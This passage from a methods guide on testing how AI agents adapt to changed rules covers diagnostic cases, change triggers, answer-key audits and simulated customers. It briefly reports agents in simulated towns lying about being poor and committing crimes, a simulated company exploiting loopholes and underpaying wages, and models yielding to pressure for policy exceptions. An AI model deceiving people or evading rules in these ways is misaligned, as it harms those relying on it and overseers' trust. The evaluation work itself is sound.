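Panavas and colleagues also show how to produce many rule versions without writing each one from scratch. They derived 65 handbooks from ten originals by changing approvers, thresholds, validity periods, routing rules and template wording, and wrote grading criteria to match each altered handbook. The best of 30 model configurations met every criterion in only 36.2% of trials. However, each trial used a single handbook, so these scores measure how well agents follow an unfamiliar policy, not how well they adapt when the rules change.

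It is best to begin with one kind of change per run. If the limit falls and the refund tool gets a new name at the same request, either change could explain a drop in the score.

### Setting the size of a change

The most useful measure of a change's size is the share of later cases that are diagnostic. To find it, the designer applies both versions of the rule to each later case and counts the cases where the results differ. In the refund office, they differ for 18 of the last 60 requests, or 30%. The table shows how that share depends on the new limit, assuming that requests are spread evenly over the days within each age band.

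| New limit | Diagnostic cases in requests 41–100 | Share | Score on those requests if the agent keeps the 30-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | about 10 | 17% | 83% |
| 14 days | 18 | 30% | 70% |
| 7 days | 33 | 55% | 45% |

An agent that never adapts scores one minus the diagnostic share, so the share equals the gap between its score and that of an agent that adapts perfectly. The share also affects how soon an agent can notice a change. If cases arrive in random order, the first diagnostic case comes after about three requests on average when the share is 30%, and after about 20 when it is 5%.

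The share depends on the cases as much as on the rule. A designer can keep the 14-day limit and raise the share by adding more requests at 15 to 30 days. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that reviews other agents' actions. They edited five families of rules, including a limit on how long a company may keep data, which they cut from 90 days to 30. They split the cases for each family evenly, with six whose right answer changed and six whose right answer stayed the same.

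The model gives two outputs, a judgement of compliance and a label of safe or unsafe. The safety label was right on all 30 diagnostic cases, those whose answer changed with the rule, so a test made only of these cases would have given it a perfect score. But it was right on only 24 of the 30 unchanged cases, because it marked six permitted 14-day retentions as unsafe. The compliance judgement was right on every unchanged case but handled both versions of the rule correctly in only 21 of the 30 diagnostic cases.

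An even split exaggerates how often the change would matter in a working office. The designer can correct for this by reporting accuracy separately for the two groups and combining them for any mix of cases:

expected score = *d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *b*

Here *d* is the diagnostic share in the office of interest, *a* is accuracy on diagnostic cases, and *b* is accuracy on the rest. An agent with *a* = 50% and *b* = 95% would score 81.5% in an office where 30% of cases are diagnostic, and about 93% where 5% are. The formula assumes that the agent's accuracy does not depend on the mix of cases, which is doubtful if the agent has to infer the rule from experience.

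With 18 diagnostic cases, the standard error of an agent's accuracy can be as high as 12 percentage points, even if the cases are independent. They usually aren't, because an agent that has worked out the new limit will get nearly all the remaining cases right. Repeating the run with different customers therefore gives more information than adding cases to a single run.

Two rule changes that alter the same share of the office's decisions can still differ in difficulty. To find out whether agents cope better with a new number than with a new authority, a designer should match the shares, say at 30% each, so that the kind of change is the main difference. Renaming a tool can't be matched this way, because it affects every refund the agent pays but changes none of the office's decisions.

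### MCPEvol-Bench and its altered tools

Researchers have documented changes to tools on a larger scale than any other kind of change. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Each server offers a set of tools, each with a description and a list of parameters.

The team first surveyed how real servers change by collecting 515 servers with 9,273 published versions and comparing each server's earliest tools with those in its latest version. Of the initial tools, 32.5% had been modified and 22.1% withdrawn, or 54.6% in all. The team also contacted 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week for three months, during which the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. An agent deployed for months is therefore likely to meet altered tools, though the survey did not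 establish how many of these changes affected what a user was entitled to.

Old versions often no longer run, so Liu and colleagues simulated further changes. They chose 123 servers with 1,272 tools and generated 201 tasks that each require several tools, such as finding a morning train from Beijing to Shanghai and adding it to a travel plan. They then defined 11 kinds of change based on the patterns in the survey.

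| Level | Alterations |
|---|---|
| Tool | Add a tool; replace a tool; remove a tool and move its function to another; add a tool and rewrite the descriptions of related ones |
| Parameter | Add optional parameters; change constraints or data types; remove parameters; add or remove parameters and update the tool's description |
| Description | Reword the tool's description; reword the parameters' descriptions; reword both |

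In each round, Claude Opus 4.5 chose one alteration for a server and edited its code, with instructions to preserve the server's existing functions. A second model, DeepSeek-Chat, wrote test cases to check that the altered tools worked. The team ran 12 models on the original servers and on the versions after three and five rounds. DeepSeek-Chat also graded how well each agent fulfilled its task, from 1 to 10.

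| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 6.13 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.23 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
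| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.46 | 4.55 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

The three best models scored almost the same on the original servers, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell much less than the other two. The two weakest models' scores barely changed, probably because they were already low. A low starting score does not explain every stable result, though, since Gemma 4 started close to GPT-4o and held steady while GPT-4o's score fell 15.5%.

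Liu and colleagues combine level and stability in one figure by subtracting the standard deviation of each task's three scores from their mean, then averaging the results over all tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 6.09, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 5.22 and GPT-5.4 at 5.20. The order of the scores doesn't affect the result, so improvement is penalised as heavily as decline. For example, a task with scores of 7, 6 and 5 receives 5, as does a task with scores of 5, 6 and 7.

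Some alterations did little harm. For the three best models, replacing a tool was associated with a gain of 0.10 points, removing parameters with a gain of 0.08, and removing a tool with a loss of 0.13. Losses were larger for adding a tool (0.96), adding a tool and rewriting related descriptions (0.90), and rewording a tool's description (0.81). These figures support only a rough ranking. When several alterations had affected a server, the team divided the change in score evenly among them, so a harmless alteration could be assigned part of a loss that another had caused. The removals were also mild by design, since another tool took over the lost function.

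The recorded failures look more like confusion than outdated habits. In one task, the train-ticket tool gained two optional parameters for the lowest and highest price. GPT-5.4 set both to zero instead of leaving them out, found no trains, and fell from a score of 10 to 4. Across the three best models, planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by about a third, while badly formed calls and wrong tool choices did not rise significantly.

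Two other experiments are harder to interpret. On 86 tasks with older versions of real servers, GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower than with the current versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 11.7% lower and Claude Opus 4.6 4.1% lower. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that real changes cause similar harm, but the older tools may have been less capable, and the team had built and screened its tasks on the original servers. The team also found that adding a memory component raised GPT-5.4's score after five rounds from 6.24 to 6.71. That gain could be a general improvement unrelated to change, since there is no matching comparison on the original servers.

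The main limitation for a rule-change test is that every run used one version of the tool set from start to finish. The agent had never worked with the old tools, so it had no routine to abandon. The drops in performance show that the altered tool sets were harder for a newcomer to use, but they don't show whether an agent would fail to adjust if the tools changed partway through the work.

### Renamed tools and changed rules

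*MCPEvol-Bench* has no alteration that only renames a tool. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) comes closer, testing changes that preserve a tool's meaning. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was given 300 requests that each required one tool call. Renaming and reordering parameters lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or two requests, and rewording descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points. Adding one similar tool lowered it by 4.7 points, but each request had originally come with a single tool, so the model had not previously had to choose between tools.

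New names alone therefore seem to hurt performance little when the agent can see the current definitions. Both studies found that adding tools hurt it more. A test of whether agents follow new rules should keep the number of tools constant, because a longer list may cause a drop in performance that looks like a failure to adapt.

Agents also fail differently when a name changes than when a rule changes. Across two sets of requests, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found 67 calls that the model made correctly before the changes and incorrectly afterwards. Of these, 65 were invalid or incomplete, so an automatic check of their form could catch them. A call that pays a refund at 20 days under a 14-day limit is valid in form, and the tool's response may not reveal the mistake. Agents probably find such silent errors harder to notice. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of code repairs after software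 interfaces change, cites work by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

*Accepted but Wrong* describes its setting as change "under a fixed obligation", which also fits a renamed refund tool. But the obligation can change while the tool keeps its name. If a field called "days" switched from counting days since purchase to days since delivery, the agent's calls would all still work, but some of its decisions would be wrong. For a rule-change test, this change belongs with changes of number or structure, whatever part of the software it touches.

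Renames are still useful as a preliminary check. An agent that cannot recover when "issue_refund" stops working and an error message lists "create_credit" is unlikely to reveal much about its grasp of refund limits. A rename partway through a run also tests whether the agent rereads its instructions when something goes wrong, which could help it handle changed policies too. Whether agents that adapt to renames also adapt to changed policies is an open question, since neither Liu and colleagues nor Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested their agents on a changed policy. Researchers could help answer it by putting the same agents through two sets of runs in the refund office, one with a new tool name at request 41 and the other with a new limit, and comparing how the agents rank in each.

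## Choosing what triggers a change: a schedule, the agent's conduct or a vote

A designer who has written two versions of a rule must also decide what triggers the switch from the first to the second. In the refund office, the limit falls at request 41 regardless of what the agent has done. The designer could instead lower the limit only after the agent has applied the 30-day limit correctly several times in a row, or let a group of agents vote on it. This choice determines whether two agents take the same test and whether the result measures adaptation.

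| Trigger | Example in the refund office | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | The limit falls at request 41 | Every agent faces the same cases under the same rules | The change may come before an agent has learned the first rule |
| The agent's conduct | The limit falls once the agent has correctly paid six refunds in a row at 15 to 30 days | The agent is following the old rule when it changes | Agents meet the change at different points, and some never meet it |
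| A vote | Ten agents run the office, and seven must agree to change the limit | The test shows which rules the agents make | Each group creates a different test for itself |

### Changes at a set point

A schedule should count cases, not steps or hours, so that agents get equal practice with the old limit. If the limit fell after 200 tool calls, an agent that makes four calls per request would have handled 50 requests, and one that makes eight would have handled 25. If the limit instead falls at request 41, both agents have handled 40 requests and have the same 18 diagnostic cases ahead of them.

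The change point can still vary between runs, as long as every agent gets the same set of variations. For example, each agent might do one run with the change at request 33, one at 41 and one at 52.

A schedule changes the rule at a fixed point whether or not the agent has learned it, so the designer will have to discard some runs in which the agent had not yet settled on the 30-day limit. A longer first period reduces the number of discarded runs but adds requests to every run, even when the agent learned the rule in ten.

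### Changes that depend on the agent's conduct

In *AbideGym*, the grid puzzle with a key that can stop working, the agent's own behaviour brings on the change. Aryan and colleagues describe the following sequence:

1. The agent starts in a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal behind the door. At this stage the key opens the door.
2. A counter records the number of steps since the agent last moved. When the count passes half of a set limit, a warning phase begins.
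3. When the count passes the full limit, the key stops working and an orange tile appears. Stepping on the tile now unlocks the door.
4. If the agent stays still for longer still, the grid grows, for example from 4×4 to 6×6 squares. New walls may appear, and the agent goes back to its starting position.

This trigger fires when an agent stalls, whether or not the agent has a settled routine. An agent that walks straight to the key and opens the door never triggers the change, however rigid its routine is. An agent that paces back and forth may not trigger it either, because each move resets the counter. The agents that do trigger it were already struggling, so a later failure could mean that they cannot adapt or that they could not solve the original puzzle.

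Aryan and colleagues suggest a better trigger for settled routines as future work. The environment could respond to low *policy entropy*, meaning that the agent nearly always picks the same action in a given situation. They trained no agents and report no experiments or scores for either trigger. They label their chart of an agent learning to use the key, then the tile, then whichever is closer as idealized. *AbideGym* is therefore a design that others could try, but it does not yet provide evidence about how agents behave.

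Entropy is hard to measure in a language model if the provider does not reveal its output probabilities. A run of correct decisions is a simpler sign that an agent has settled into a routine. Psychologists use this trigger in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which changes the rule after ten correct sorts in a row.

In the refund office, the trigger might be six correct decisions in a row on requests made 15 to 30 days after purchase. If an agent decides each of these correctly with probability *p*, the average number it needs to complete a run of *r* correct decisions is

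(*p*^(−*r*) − 1) / (1 − *p*)

An agent that never errs needs six diagnostic cases to trigger the change, which takes about 20 requests because only 30% of requests fall in the diagnostic age band. An agent that is right 80% of the time needs about 14 cases, or 47 requests. If every run stops at request 100, the first agent has about 24 diagnostic cases left after the change and the second about 16. An agent that guesses needs 126 cases on average, so most of its runs would end before the change.

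The designer can remove part of this difference by giving every agent the same list of 60 requests after the change, whenever it comes. It also helps to limit how long the run waits for the change, for instance by ending it if the agent has not met the criterion by request 80. The agents will still have had different amounts of practice with the old limit, which could make it harder or easier to abandon. To check for this, the designer can record when the change came for each agent, then run a second copy of the agent with the change at the same request as another agent's.

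### Rules that the participants make

People in real institutions often have a say in their rules. *Institutional preferences in the laboratory* (Zhong, Frey and colleagues, 2025) separates "first-order" choices within an economic game from "second-order" choices between games. A scheduled change tests only first-order choices, since the agent decides on refunds but someone else sets the refund limit. In a self-governing simulation, agents make both kinds of choice.

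*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives law-making to a separate language model instead of the participants. At set intervals, this legislator reviews the lawsuits that agents have filed, especially those where the judge found no applicable law, and decides whether to add, change or remove a law. The timing follows a schedule, but the content of each change depends on what the agents have done.

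In the main experiment, a company tried to maximise its profit and three workers tried to maximise their welfare, an index of pay, hours, savings and workplace safety. The simulation covered four months, with two rounds of action per month, and the team ran each setting six times. Workers' welfare averaged 67.5 (standard deviation 7.2) where laws could develop from nothing and 58.8 (standard deviation 11.8) where there was no legal system. If the standard deviations describe the spread across the six runs, the gap is about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

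The company did respond to new laws. When the legislator closed one loophole, the company looked for another way to cut costs, a pattern that Wang and colleagues call "cat-and-mouse". In a setting that began with a minimum hourly wage of 30, the company sometimes paid 29.5 and went back to 30 when the workers sued.

These responses are a kind of adaptation, but the experiment does not measure how well the company adapts. Each new law was a reaction to the company's earlier conduct, so a more inventive company would have faced more laws. The setting without a legal system also had no judges or penalties, so its lower welfare could reflect the lack of any law. Showing what changing the laws added would require a comparison with a fixed set of laws.

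### The five Emergence World runs

The best-known self-governing simulation is a town of ten agents built by the start-up Emergence AI. The company ran five versions for 15 days each. Four versions each used a different model to control all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of those four models. The agents had the same roles, tools and starting rules in every version, and they had to earn credits to buy the energy that kept them alive.

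In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), agents in a simulated town could change the rules by vote. The town began with a constitution of five articles. Any agent could propose an amendment, which passed if 70% of all agents supported it. The proposer counted as a supporter, so a proposal needed six more votes in a full town. A language model working in the background then carried out the decision, which could add an article, register a new tool or remove an agent.

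The survival and crime figures below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account from May 2026. The figures for new articles come from Akkil and colleagues. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson.

| Model in control | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | 15 |
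| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |

The two sources do not fully agree. For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues attribute 237 violations to individual agents, while the company reports 352 crimes.

The agents in the Claude town passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public research claims be testable. Over the whole run, they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Emergence AI itself suggests that the agents were rubber-stamping proposals.

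None of these figures measures adaptation to a rule change. The bans on violence, theft and arson applied from the first day, so the crime count measures how well agents obeyed the original rules. Akkil and colleagues counted the new articles but did not measure whether agents obeyed them. The crime count also omits lying, which the rules banned. When the team checked agents' claims against the credit records, it confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town of an agent falsely claiming to be poor, the most in any town.

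Angelo (2026) reported the survival and crime figures in the *Fortune* article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. The article presents the towns as a comparison of models and does not mention that the figures come from one run of each configuration. Emergence AI discloses this in its own account and adds that it is making no causal claims about the models.

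### Why adaptation and law-making are hard to separate

Suppose two groups of agents each run a refund office and can vote on the refund limit. The first group keeps the limit at 30 days and makes no mistakes. The second cuts it to 14 days at request 41, and some of its members keep paying refunds at 20 days. The first group scores better, but it never faced a diagnostic case, so its score doesn't measure whether its members could have adapted.

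Even if both groups changed their rules, one might choose harder rules than the other. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) measured how much difference rules alone can make. Four buyers and four sellers, all played by the same language model, could each trade one unit per period. The buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain is 120, from three trades that match the three highest values with the three lowest costs.

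Chupilkin changed only the trading rules and kept the values, costs and pay-off instructions the same. In a *call market*, all agents submit sealed prices and a program matches them. In a *posted-offer market*, sellers set prices and buyers choose among them. A *posted-bid market* reverses these roles. In a *continuous double auction*, agents arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer or make a new one. In *bilateral bargaining*, random pairs each exchange one proposal. The table shows the share of the possible gain that agents achieved. For each model and set of rules, it covers ten markets of five periods.

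| Trading rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Posted-offer market | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Posted-bid market | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% |

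Gemini ranked first in the call market and last in the continuous double auction. The results of two identical groups of Gemini agents could therefore differ by 65 points if one group voted for the call market and the other for the auction. A single rule also had a large effect in *House Rules*, a study of agents that trade code, where removing public reviews cut purchases over three hours from 12.2 to 2.5.

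Chupilkin's experiment covers one small market, and the rules never changed during a run, so it cannot show how agents cope with a rule change. Its results still imply that a designer cannot attribute a difference between two self-governing groups to the agents until both groups have worked under the same rules.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, traced a failure to the law-making. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and any agent that cannot cover its needs starves. The agents write laws as short programs, test them on a copy of the fishery and pass them by majority vote. In the hardest version, the fishery cannot feed all five, so without savings the group has to shrink. Only 2.5% of self-governing groups completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

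The agents had seen that expelling a member could relieve the scarcity. Across all versions of the game, 16.9% of proposals were laws whose preview named a member to expel, but only 1.6% of those laws passed. An observer who saw only the starvation might conclude that the agents had not noticed the scarcity.

The same success rate can result from quite different laws. Two changes to the set-up each raised the rate to 27.5%, or 11 runs out of 40. When Rehm turned on extended reasoning, all 11 successful groups had removed members. When groups began with a shared reserve instead, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members and redistributed the reserve.

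In *NomicLaw* (2025), by contrast, agents make rules that never take effect. Over five rounds, they propose rules for a legal dilemma, vote on them and earn points when their own proposal wins. The game can therefore show how agents argue and vote, but not how they behave under a new law.

### Repeating, branching and replaying

The simplest fix is to repeat the whole simulation. Agents in a town influence one another, so a run with ten agents gives only one observation of what happens to the town. If an outcome never occurs in *n* runs, its probability could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at 95% confidence. That limit is 95% after one run, so one town's survival is almost no evidence that such towns usually survive. The limit falls to 63% after three runs and 26% after ten.

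Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and reports that the broad pattern was consistent, so the contrast between the orderly Claude town and the collapsed Grok town is probably more than luck. But the company does not report the number of runs or how much the results varied, so smaller contrasts, such as 15 new articles against 12, mean little.

Rehm's results suggest that detecting a moderate effect can require more than 40 runs per condition. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups that finished without starvation from 52.5% to 75.0%, with 40 runs in each condition. This gain was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons (*p* = 0.21).

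Repeating the simulation makes an average more reliable, but each group still has its own laws. A designer can also save the simulation's state just before a new law takes effect and run it twice from there, once with the law and once without. The two runs start with the same history, members and resources, and differ only in the law.

Replaying one group's laws on another separates the group that makes the rules from the group that has to follow them. The designer records each law and when it took effect, then imposes the same sequence on a second group as a fixed schedule. With two groups, there are four combinations of group and laws, shown here with invented scores.

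| | Under group A's laws | Under group B's laws |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 75 |
| Group B | 85 | 70 |

If each group had lived only under its own laws, the only scores would have been 90 and 70. The full table shows that 15 points of that 20-point gap come from the laws, since both groups score 15 points higher under A's laws. The other five come from differences between the groups. In real data, each group might also do unusually well under its own laws, perhaps because its members remember the debate.

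Rehm used a limited form of replay to study voting. Mistral Small 4 had written a conservation rule during one run, with a clause that could expel a member, and Rehm put versions of this rule to eight models under matched conditions. The models approved it 8% of the time when the expulsion was immediate and the preview named the member, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no effects. Because the voters had no part in the rule's history, the difference must come from the timing of the expulsion and what the ballot showed. The replay did not test how the models would behave once the rule was in force.

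Replay is easiest when the laws are programs, as in Rehm's fishery. Emergence World's articles are prose, so another group might interpret "inactivity" differently. If a law names a member or refers to an event that does not exist in the second group's world, the designer has to rewrite or drop it. For a test of a single agent, the designer can hold the vote in advance and deliver its result at request 41, with the record of the debate. The agent then works in an institution that makes its own laws, and every other agent can take the same test.

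## Checking that every changed case has a justified right answer

For every case, the designer needs the right answer under each version of the rules and a reason for that answer. Mistakes do the most damage on diagnostic cases, where an outdated answer key would penalise agents for adapting.

A designer can check the answers in five steps:

1. Run a reference solver on every case under every rule version.
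2. Write the executable rules a second time, from the policy text alone, and compare the two programs' answers.
3. Run scripted agents with known scores through the checker.
4. Have at least two people decide a sample of cases independently.
5. Repair or remove every case that has two defensible answers.

### Checking by program

The refund office has 100 requests and two rule versions, so the reference solver produces 200 answers. The two versions should give different answers for exactly 30 requests, the ones made 15 to 30 days after purchase. A difference on any other request points to a fault. For instance, if the answers differ for a request made on day 14, the new program is probably treating the last permitted day as too late.

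A solver that reads the rule files shows what the right answer is, but not whether an agent could have found it. A second solver should therefore use the agent's tools and talk to the same customer. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use such a solver in *A Matter of TASTE* to check computer-generated customer-service tasks. A verifier agent attempts each task and gets the correct tool calls as a hint, but in shuffled order and with some details masked. If it fails, the program generates the task again. In the refund office, the second solver would fail if the order record lacked a purchase date.

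Rerunning the reference program cannot show that it matches the written policy, because the program will repeat any mistakes it contains. Xiao and Cai found an example in a set of 300 tax problems. The tax form requires a negative result from one subtraction to be entered as zero, but the reference program omitted this step. For one taxpayer, it carried −$1,090 forward and calculated a refund of $387 instead of a bill of $703. Adding the step changed 27 of the 300 answers and cut the gap between two models' scores from 14 problems to four.

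A second program, written by someone who has not seen the first, can expose faults in the first. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) used this method to check labels of whether agents had complied with the policy in 1,980 recorded *τ-bench* runs. The second program revealed that the first had paired some actions with the results of other actions, because it relied on identifiers that most runs reuse. A separate audit of the labels found rules that were stricter than the policy. For example, when a customer asked for "New York" and the agent booked JFK airport, the old labels counted the airport as one the customer had never named.

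Two errors can also cancel out. In another tax problem that Xiao and Cai examined, the program applied a $2,000 exemption twice for the taxpayer's father and never for the taxpayer. The total of $4,000 was right, so comparing totals would have missed both errors. The refund program should therefore report the limit it applied and the days it counted, as well as its decision.

The checker needs its own test. In a simulated office task, the agent has to tell each manager the cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai sent the checker replies with the right cost and the opposite verdict on the budget, and it gave them full marks. For the refund office, a designer can work out in advance what simple scripted agents should score:

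| Scripted agent | Correct score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Switches from 30 days to 14 at request 41 | 100 |
| Applies 14 days throughout | 88 |
| Applies 30 days throughout | 82 |
| Pays every request | 62 |
| Refuses every request | 38 |

Any other total means that the checker, the rules or the mix of cases is faulty.

### Having people decide a sample

The reviewers should work from the policy and the record, without seeing the answer key or each other's decisions. In a small test, they can decide all 30 diagnostic cases and a selection of the rest. A larger test may require sampling, but even if reviewers find no errors in 50 randomly chosen cases, the error rate could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence).

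Reviewers should also write down the clause and the limit behind each decision, because they can agree on the outcome but disagree about the reason. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark, five reviewers checked all 1,000 recorded agent runs. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict in only five runs but made 165 corrections to more detailed labels, such as how the agent had failed. The reviewers for *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected data-engineering benchmark, also agreed more about whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault (0.85) than about the exact cause (0.76), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

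When reviewers disagree, the policy may support both answers. Xiao and Cai describe an airline problem whose rules do not say which of a passenger's bags get the free allowance. One choice gives a total of $1,019 and another gives $949, but the answer key accepts only $949. Adding an instruction to choose the cheapest allocation would remove the ambiguity.

A program can find some of these cases by grouping those that look identical to the agent and flagging any group with more than one right answer. In a benchmark of policy violations, Xiao and Cai found 279 such groups, containing 780 records. In a rule-change test, the comparison has to include the date and everything the agent has seen so far, because two requests at 20 days can have different right answers before and after the change.

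The type of repair determines whether old results remain usable. Xiao and Cai point out that a designer who corrects only the answer key or the checker can rescore existing runs, while a change to the text that agents read requires new runs. A rule-change test also needs new runs if agents received feedback based on the wrong answers, because that feedback may have affected their later decisions.

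An experiment by Xiao and Cai suggests that this influence can be large. They gave three models 69 bankruptcy problems with some of the working filled in. Haiku 5.5 solved 50 problems with the benchmark's original figures, some of which were wrong, 68 with corrected figures, and all 69 with no figures supplied. The other two models also solved all 69 with no figures, but correcting the figures changed their results by at most two problems.

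### Cases that straddle the change

Some customers will buy while the refund limit is 30 days and ask for a refund after it changes to 14. Suppose the new policy reads, "From 1 June, the refund limit is 14 days." This gives an *effective date*, the date from which a rule version applies, but leaves unclear whether the purchase, the request or the office's decision must fall on or after that date for the new limit to apply.

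The four customers below each ask for a refund 20 days after purchase. The last three columns show the right answer if the limit depends on the date of the purchase, the request or the decision.

| Bought | Asked | Decided | By purchase date | By request date | By decision date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | 25 May | 25 May | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| 10 May | 30 May | 2 June | Refund | Refund | Refuse |
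| 20 May | 9 June | 9 June | Refund | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3 June | 23 June | 23 June | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

A *transitional clause* specifies how a new rule applies to matters that began under the old one. A new refund rule might include this clause: "The 14-day limit applies to every request received on or after 1 June, whatever the purchase date. Earlier requests keep the 30-day limit, even if the office decides them later." Under this clause, the customer who bought on 10 May gets a refund and the one who bought on 20 May does not.

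The executable version must choose the limit by the date of the request. A program that loads the rules in force when it runs would wrongly refuse the customer who asked on 30 May, so the test should include at least one request that was waiting when the limit changed.

The choice of clause can also remove the cases that show whether an agent noticed the change. Suppose the office handles four requests a day, so that requests 41 to 100 arrive from 1 to 15 June. If the purchase date sets the limit, the 18 requests made 15 to 30 days after purchase all concern May purchases, so the office owes all 18 refunds. An agent that never noticed the change would score 100%, while one that applied the 14-day limit to every request from 41 onward would score 82%.

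A designer who prefers this more generous clause has to run the office for longer, because the new limit could not bar any request until 16 June. From then until 30 June, requests made 15 to 30 days after purchase would include purchases from both months, so the agent would have to check each purchase date. From 1 July, the 14-day limit would cover all of them.

A customer might also post a return before a change and have it arrive afterwards, or a supervisor might still be considering a request when the limit falls. The clause should specify which event counts, and the record should include that event's date. If the policy cannot settle a case without a long list of exceptions, the designer can leave the case out.

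### What audits found in *τ-bench*

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of *τ-bench*. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by including a cancellation that the policy did not allow. Eight gave the customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight had errors in the database, a tool or the grading.

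The 13 agents in the study had, on average, a 20.8% chance of solving a task five times in a row across all 50 tasks, and a 40.0% chance across the 25 sound ones. Their average chance on the flawed tasks was therefore less than 2%.

Even careful auditors disagree about which tasks are flawed. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, had already audited the same benchmark and released a corrected version. They and Kirgis and colleagues agree on whether a task is flawed for 41 of the 50 airline tasks. If each team had flagged as many tasks as it did, but at random, they would have agreed on about 25. The agreement is therefore good, but nine tasks remain in dispute.

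Kirgis and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditors. GPT-5 found 92% of the tasks that the human audit had flagged and Claude found 96%, but people judged about a third of the tasks GPT-5 flagged, and a quarter of those Claude flagged, to be sound. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, asked models to score how well each task's expected behaviour fitted its policy and description. The scores correlated moderately to strongly with one person's ratings of 50 tasks. So a designer can reasonably use a model to draw up a shortlist, but people should decide which cases are faulty. Koren and colleagues add that *τ³-bench*, a later version of the benchmark, fixes problems found in earlier ones.

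Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did worse. This is an efficient way to find answer keys that mark good work wrong, but it will miss checks that accept bad work. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such checks in five coding benchmarks. They wrote new tests from each task's stated requirements and kept only those that the reference solution passed. Of 4,487 solutions that the benchmarks had accepted, 34.4% failed at least one new test. Reviewers of a rule-change test should also examine some cases that the agents appear to have got right.

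### Simulated customers

The language model that plays the customer can make mistakes that look like the agent's. Among the *τ-bench* tasks that Kirgis and colleagues flagged, the customer confuses the direction of a flight in one and cancels a booking instead of asking for a certificate in another. A simulated refund customer who gives the wrong purchase date could lead a competent agent to the wrong decision. The agent should be able to confirm the date in the order record, and the designer should search the logs for customers who didn't follow their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users separately from agents on whether they follow instructions, but it doesn't measure how closely they resemble real people.

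Simulated users differ from real people in ways that matter here. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 *τ-bench* tasks. The simulators offered more information at the start and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) included people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

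After a refund limit falls, a real customer might well insist that it was 30 days last week. A more compliant simulated customer puts less pressure on the agent to keep applying the old rule, so the test may overstate how well the agent would stick to the new one. Kirgis and colleagues found that models differed widely under such pressure. When customers pressed for exceptions, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though their overall scores were similar.

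### PolicyBank and the required policy

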